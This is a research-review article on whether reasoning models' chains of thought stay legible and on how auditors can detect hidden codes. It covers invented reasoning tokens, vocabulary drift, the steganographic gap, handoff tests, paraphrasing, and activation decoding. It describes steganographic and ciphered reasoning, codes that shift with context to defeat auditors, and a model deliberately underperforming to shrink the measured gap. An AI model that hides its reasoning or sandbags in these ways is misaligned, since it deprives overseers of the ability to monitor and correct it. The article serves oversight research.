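Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested about 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 open-weight models. They gave two small models longer and longer parts of each text and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped the small models. Across the whole set, accuracy and helpfulness correlated at −0.39.

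Capable models aren't always hard to follow, however. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate writers, and their reasoning ranked first and third for helpfulness, though it was also much longer. A developer can get accurate and helpful reasoning from the same model, but may have to pay for more tokens.

### Reasoning in invented tokens

Some researchers replace the words in a model's reasoning on purpose, mainly to save time and money. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary. Before answering, the model writes up to 128 of these tokens instead of reasoning in English.

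The tokens have no meaning at first, so the model must be trained to use them. In the first stage, it sees the question, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. It can attend to the solution while processing the new tokens, but only to the question and the new tokens while producing the answer, so any information it needs from the solution must pass through the new tokens. The model is then trained to write the tokens from the question alone, and finally reinforcement learning rewards good answers.

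The table compares this method with written reasoning for Qwen3-8B, which had its built-in thinking mode switched off. The token counts are averages and include the answer.

| Test | Score with written reasoning | Tokens | Score with invented tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 |
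| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

On MATH-500, the model used 11.6 times fewer tokens and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The AIME result is less impressive than it looks, because the model may have done much of its reasoning in words. It could write at most 128 invented tokens, so it must have written more than 3,300 ordinary ones.

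The order of the invented tokens mattered. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the same as the original model's 82.4%. Cutting the sequence off after 32 tokens lowered accuracy to 84.6%. Inserting identical pause tokens gave only 78.6%, so the benefit didn't come from having more positions for computation alone.

Such tests show that the model uses the sequence, but they don't show what any single token means or whether it means the same thing in algebra as in geometry. During reinforcement learning, one token became much more common than the rest. Ramji and colleagues suggest that it is useful in many settings, but it could also be close to a filler. They compare the uneven token frequencies to word frequencies in natural languages. This similarity is weak evidence that the tokens have stable meanings, because a common token can mean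 something different each time it appears.

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tie their invented tokens to text from the start. They turn written reasoning into an image, compress the image into a sequence of learned tokens, and train a decoder to recover the original text from them. A language model then learns to reason in these tokens. The sequences are up to 20 times shorter than the text, and Chang and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods that reason without words on five sets of mathematics problems.

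A decoder makes it easier to check what the tokens mean, but the model may not use them the way the decoder translates them. Chang and colleagues address this by giving the decoded text to a second model and rewarding the first if the second then answers correctly. However, the second model also sees the question, so it may solve an easy problem by itself. The first model then gets the reward even if the decoded text is useless.

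Other methods pass vectors instead of tokens from one step to the next. Chang and colleagues cite analyses in which these vectors often became very similar to one another and had little effect on the answer. If vectors do carry the reasoning, how much of it is hidden depends on whether people can read them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that revises its text over many steps instead of writing it one token at a time. The upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't read what passes between these steps, and 1.1 times if they can.

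### An early warning or a language that is hard to leave

*The Unintelligibility is Ours* argues that odd reasoning mostly imitates the way people write quick notes. Its main example is DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalised long reasoning. On puzzles about animals, the model shortened "dog" to "Dg". This abbreviation takes more tokens, even though it looks like the start of a more efficient code, because "dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens with the model's abbreviations and would have taken 89 with the full words.

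The essay also describes a Chinese phrase with one wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by pronunciation. A model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the error from human text.

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) offers similar evidence. A model trained without supervision of its reasoning vocabulary increasingly used ordinary words such as "premise" and "reasoning". A model that begins with human language may therefore keep most of it even when training doesn't constrain its wording.

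Critics of the essay reply that written reasoning can drift without becoming more efficient. People's private notes also become hard for others to read, because nobody else has to understand them. On this view, o3's changing use of "watchers" is an early warning, even though the word is no shorter or more precise than "graders". OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex may be a further sign. According to documentation quoted by one commenter, 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, although the foreign words often made sense in context.

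Readable reasoning in a finished model is also weak evidence that reasoning stays readable by itself, because developers may have trained for readability. Commenters say that Anthropic directly trained the reasoning of its earlier Claude models, and that later ones learned from that reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded V3.2 for sticking to one language. Defenders of the essay object that this explanation can account for any readable model, so no observation would count against drift. They also point out that later OpenAI models may have learned their odd words from o3's reasoning, so they may not be independent examples.

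The evidence that some words drifted in meaning is fairly strong for o3, where OpenAI could compare successive stages of training. The evidence for a private code that encodes whole calculations is much weaker, because the observed examples are mostly jargon, shorthand, loops or possible server faults. Developers could help establish how common drift is by publishing reasoning from successive training stages of models rewarded only for correct answers, along with those models' earlier training data.

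## How an auditor can test an unfamiliar code

Legibility depends on the reader. A recipe in Danish, for example, is clear to a Danish cook but useless to most other people. An auditor who suspects a private code therefore first has to decide who should be able to follow the text. The auditor can then compare the information that reader extracts from the text with the information the model extracts.

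### What a text is worth to two readers

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into a measure in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. Steganography means hiding a message in text that looks ordinary. Older detection methods compare a suspicious text with innocent ones, but nobody has a collection of reasoning texts known to contain no hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure what readers can do with a text rather than how unusual it looks.

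They compare two readers. The receiver may know the code, and is usually the model that wrote the text. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt a task with known answers, with and without the text. If $U(X)$ is a reader's best average score from the task $X$ alone, and $U(X,Z)$ its best average score when it also has the text $Z$, then the text's value to that reader is

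$$I = U(X,Z) - U(X)$$

The steganographic gap $\Delta$ is the difference between the two readers' values, and dividing it by the receiver's value gives a normalised gap:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

Suppose a fresh copy of the model scores 90 with the text, an outsider scores 55 with it, and both score 50 without it. The text raises the copy's score by 40 points and the outsider's by 5. The gap between these gains is 35 points, or 0.875 when divided by the copy's gain, so the outsider misses seven eighths of the benefit the copy gets from the text.

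Final scores alone could hide this. An outsider who knows the subject well might score 85 without the text and 88 with it, which is close to the copy's 90 even though the text added only 3 points.

The definition also treats misleading text and gibberish alike. It assumes each reader uses their best strategy, so if readers are free to ignore the text, its value can't fall below zero. In practice, researchers ask a model to base its answer on the text. A reader who takes a private code literally could then drop from 50 to 20, giving a normalised gap of 1.75, above the theoretical maximum of 1. Auditors should report such drops separately, because text that misleads people is more dangerous than text they can't use.

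### What changes the gap

Current models are poor at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues created codes to test the measure. The simplest was ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "dog" becomes "qbt". Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning, and they enciphered some of the words before showing the text to the sentinel. When the sentinel was the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all enciphered. For a smaller sentinel, the gap was negative when few words were enciphered, because the smaller model needed the help more.

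In another experiment, models had to track a coin through a series of flips. The researchers trained one model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another to also use "East" and "West" as alternatives for the same two outcomes. For a model trained on neither code, the normalised gap was 0.70 on the two-word code and 0.92 on the four-word code. For the model trained on "Sun" and "Moon", the four-word code also contained two unfamiliar words, but the gap was only 0.29. The words it had learned probably helped it interpret the others. An auditor therefore can't estimate the gap by counting unfamiliar words.

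The task matters as much as the reader. ROT-13 leaves digits unchanged, so a sentinel could still use enciphered reasoning to answer mathematics problems, and the gap was close to zero. The researchers also inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some texts. When the task was to detect these remarks, the gap rose sharply as the researchers enciphered more words. An auditor who tests only whether readers can predict the answer could miss a hidden remark about something else.

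Anwar and colleagues also trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each one from its summary. In the training data, English applicants always failed and Welsh applicants always succeeded, so the model learned to write negatively about the English and positively about the Welsh. The original model, without this training, could predict the decisions from the summaries just as well, with 88% accuracy, so the convention the trained model had invented was not a private code.

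The normalised gap in that test was −1.00, which makes the difference look larger than it was. The summary raised the trained model's accuracy by only 11 percentage points and the original model's, which had started lower, by about 22. When the receiver gains little from a text, small differences produce extreme ratios, so both gains should be reported along with the gap.

A positive gap may only mean that the sentinel is less capable, so it doesn't show that a model is hiding anything. Anwar and colleagues recommend using several sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code. But the most powerful sentinel isn't always the best at decoding. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 generally recovered more than those based on GPT-5.

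The gap can also be too small. A receiver that deliberately does badly on the task will appear to gain little from its own text, and the test doesn't detect information that the receiver uses only later.

### Handing the reasoning to a weaker model

A handoff test is a more active test of legibility because the reader has to continue the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues had small models finish problems from parts of other models' reasoning. A model could do well by stating the answer early in its reasoning, so they repeated the analysis using only the parts before the answer first appeared. The ranking of the models that wrote the reasoning stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84.

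They also tested whether reasoning that is easy to continue is easy to check. A small model judged whether reasoning texts, some with planted errors, were correct. On competition mathematics, its flags were more often right for writers whose reasoning had been more helpful in the handoff test (a correlation of 0.90). On graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared after they controlled for length. They suggest that the small model lacked the facts it needed to check the science.

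*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) uses handoffs as a training method. It defines a strong model's solution as intelligible to a weaker model if handing control to the weaker model at random points doesn't cause failure. In tandem training, a "senior" model and a "junior" model write a solution together, and a coin toss decides which of them writes each word. If the final answer is right, training makes the senior more likely to write such solutions, while the junior stays unchanged. Training therefore favors text that the junior can continue without making a serious mistake.

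The senior model was a version of Llama-2-7B trained on grade-school mathematics problems. It had learned to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, a notation that the junior, an ordinary Llama-2 chat model, didn't use. Within 20 training updates, the share of the senior's answers with this notation fell from 99% to 0%. The share stayed at 99% when the senior trained in the same way but wrote alone, so the handoffs between the models caused the change.

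At that point the senior solved 33% of the problems by itself, down from 39% before training but still above the junior's 24%. Training alone also lowered accuracy, from 40% to 34%, which suggests the loss came mostly from the researchers' simple training method.

Tandem training adapts the senior model's writing to the junior model rather than to people in general. When the junior answered in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior switched from English to the junior's language within 50 to 80 updates. An auditor who reads only English would have found the reasoning harder to follow after training. West and colleagues also suggest that training both models at once might require safeguards against private codes.

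In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to harder mathematics with a newer training method. The senior and junior both started as Qwen3-4B, and only the senior trained further. In the test, the two models took turns writing one line each. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of four attempts was right.

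| Training | Senior alone | With the junior | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward for correct answers | 55.6 | 52.4 | 94.3% |
| Same, with a strong penalty for departing from the junior's wording | 50.2 | 49.2 | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.9 | 54.7 | 99.8% |

The scores have standard errors of about two points, so the tandem-trained model's 2.3-point advantage with the junior is modest, although it led on all four sets of problems. The strong penalty also made handoffs lower the scores less, but its main effect was to weaken the senior. Tandem training did not weaken the senior, and the junior also predicted the senior's next token better than after ordinary training.

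A successful handoff doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior because, as Jiao and colleagues point out, the junior may have solved part of the problem on its own, or the senior may have corrected its mistakes. An auditor could test for this by replacing the senior's lines with lines from another problem. If the junior did nearly as well, it probably wasn't using the senior's reasoning. The two models also began as identical copies, so they may share conventions that an unrelated reader doesn't know.

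### Rewording a chain of thought

A model could hide information in its formatting, for example by using a numbered list for "yes" and a bulleted list for "no", and refer back to the list style later. Researchers can test whether a model relies on such details by rewording its reasoning and measuring how much accuracy falls.

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025) describes a test on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experimenters took 10,000 of its correct mathematical chains of thought and had an older Claude model reword them in a standard style. They trained the base model, which had not yet learned to reason in this way, on either the original or the reworded chains. The two resulting models reached almost the same accuracy on new problems. Training on empty reasoning, or on counting from 1 to 3,000 before answering, gave much worse results, so the content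 of the reasoning mattered.

A comment below the post gives a rough upper limit on how much hidden reasoning adds to accuracy. If the rewording destroyed at least a fifth of any hidden information, that information added at most five times the small loss in accuracy, or about 7 percentage points. Written reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. The estimate assumes that each piece of hidden information is about equally useful, and nobody measured how much of it the rewording destroyed.

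Retraining introduces other uncertainties. Anwar and colleagues point out that the base model might fail to learn a code even from the original texts, in which case rewording them would make no difference. Accuracy could also fall for a reason unrelated to any code, such as the rewording having removed a necessary step.

Researchers can avoid retraining by rewording each paragraph while the model is still working, but the interruption may itself worsen the model's performance. Asking Claude to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any rewording, lowered its accuracy by 7%. The test therefore needs a control with the same interruptions and unchanged wording.

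Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, let the model finish its reasoning before they reword it. If $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning and $p_{\text{para}}$ the probability of the same answer after the reworded version, their score is

$$\mathrm{Para} = \frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-\big(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}}\big)}$$

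A score of 0 means rewording made no difference, and a score near −1 is meant to show that the answer depended heavily on the exact wording. But the score exaggerates small changes when the model is very confident. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 gives −0.74, while a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 gives −0.82, so the probabilities are worth reporting too.

To test their rewording score, Liu and colleagues trained a model to reason with a fixed codebook that replaced numerals and key words. They also trained models whose reasoning was irrelevant to the answer. A model that doesn't use its reasoning would get a perfect rewording score, so they used two further scores to tell these cases apart. For one, they deleted the reasoning, and for the other, they replaced it with reasoning about a different kind of problem.

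Rewording is a weak test for false meanings, as it is with explanations of activations. A model that writes "double" when it means "half" might also read "twice" as "half", so rewording wouldn't lower its accuracy.

A paraphraser can also work as a translator if it is trained to make the text clearer to outsiders. Anwar and colleagues trained one to reduce the gap between receiver and sentinel on the coin task and penalized it for changing the receiver's answer. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the text more useful to the sentinel rather than less useful to the receiver.

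### Decoding a cipher from the activations

A model's activations may show what its text means even when outsiders can't read it. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. They converted about 85,500 of the model's reasoning texts to ROT-13 and trained it to write its reasoning in the cipher but answer in English.

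They then asked the trained model 50 questions that each required two intermediate steps. To name the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, for example, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. It answered 72% correctly. Its enciphered reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling mistakes.

To decode the reasoning, Fang and Marks used the logit lens to read tokens from earlier layers. They didn't use the cipher's key or the original model. While the model was partway through an enciphered word, the lens often showed the corresponding English word. This worked best around layer 58 and much worse at layer 40.

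The raw output was a string of fragments, such as "now question asking for capital city state capital York Albany correct?" Fang and Marks removed repeated words and words with low scores. A small language model then turned the fragments into readable paragraphs, and a larger one rated their similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10. Fang and Marks report substantial accuracy. Dropping the low-scoring words improved the ratings significantly, while averaging over several layers hardly helped. The ratings measure overall similarity, so a highly rated paragraph may still contain wrong words.

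ROT-13 is an easy case because each enciphered word corresponds to exactly one English word, and anyone who suspects the cipher can undo it without seeing the activations. The model had also learned to reason in English before its cipher training, which made only limited changes and left the matrix used by the logit lens untouched. The model could therefore keep reasoning in something close to English and convert the words near the end. Fang and Marks acknowledge that a code that developed during reinforcement learning might be more complex and correspond less neatly to English.

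They could also measure their success because they knew the true text. An auditor facing an unknown code would need another way to check a proposed translation. The auditor could give the translation to a sentinel and see whether it closed the gap on new texts. A translation that assigned the same words to the wrong signs should help much less.

### Whether stability helps the auditor

A stable code can be harder to notice than an unstable one. If a model's signs changed meaning unpredictably, the model would misread its own reasoning and make mistakes that an auditor could see. A model with a stable code can keep getting the right answers and pass every round-trip test. But once an auditor suspects that a model is using a code, a stable one is much easier to learn, because every new example is evidence about the same set of meanings.

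Codebreaking shows how quickly the evidence can add up. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet always stands for the same other letter. There are $26!$ possible keys, so identifying one takes $\log_2 26!$, or 88.4 bits. English text is partly predictable, which means that most wrong keys soon produce nonsense. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits but carries only about 1.5 in ordinary English, leaving 3.2 bits of redundancy. By an estimate due to the mathematician Claude Shannon, the number of letters needed to determine the key is

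$$n \approx \frac{\text{bits in the key}}{\text{redundancy per letter}} = \frac{88.4}{3.2} \approx 28$$

This is the length at which only one key is likely to produce sensible English. Finding that key may still take a lot of work, though in practice a longer text makes it easier.

The same reasoning applies to codes made of words. There are 120 ways to assign five animal names, so identifying the right one takes only 6.9 bits, and a sentence such as "The cat barked at the postman" rules out many of them. But if the model wrote only bare lists in which all five names were equally common and appeared in random order, the redundancy would be zero, and no amount of text would reveal the code. The auditor would need other evidence, such as the pictures the lists describe.

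Models can sometimes learn a fixed code without special training. When Anwar and colleagues made sentinels reason for longer about the coin texts, the sentinels more often decoded "Sun" as heads and "Moon" as tails, and the gap shrank. This code had only two words, and the flips provided clues.

A code that changes with context can defeat this approach. Suppose a model switched to an unrelated letter substitution every 20 letters. Each stretch would provide about 64 bits of evidence, less than the 88.4 needed, and collecting more stretches wouldn't help because each would use a different substitution. If the switches followed a rule stored in the model's weights, the auditor could in principle learn the rule, but might need examples from every context in which the meanings differ. Further training can change the rule, so the auditor would have to retest the codebook on each new version of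 the model.

Shannon's estimate also assumes that the auditor can recognise the right solution because it reads as good English. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes a possible kind of "alien reasoning", in which a model uses concepts that have no straightforward translation into human language. Reading it would be like reading a proof in a very abstract area of mathematics without the training. A codebook can't solve this, because there is no familiar word to put next to the sign.

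An auditor could still study how the model uses such a sign, including when it appears and which conclusions follow it. Another model might learn these patterns well enough to continue the reasoning. The handoff test and the steganographic gap would then both suggest that the text was legible, even though people might understand it no better than before. If the purpose is human oversight, the sentinel should therefore be a person, or a model whose understanding has been compared with people's on the same kind of text.
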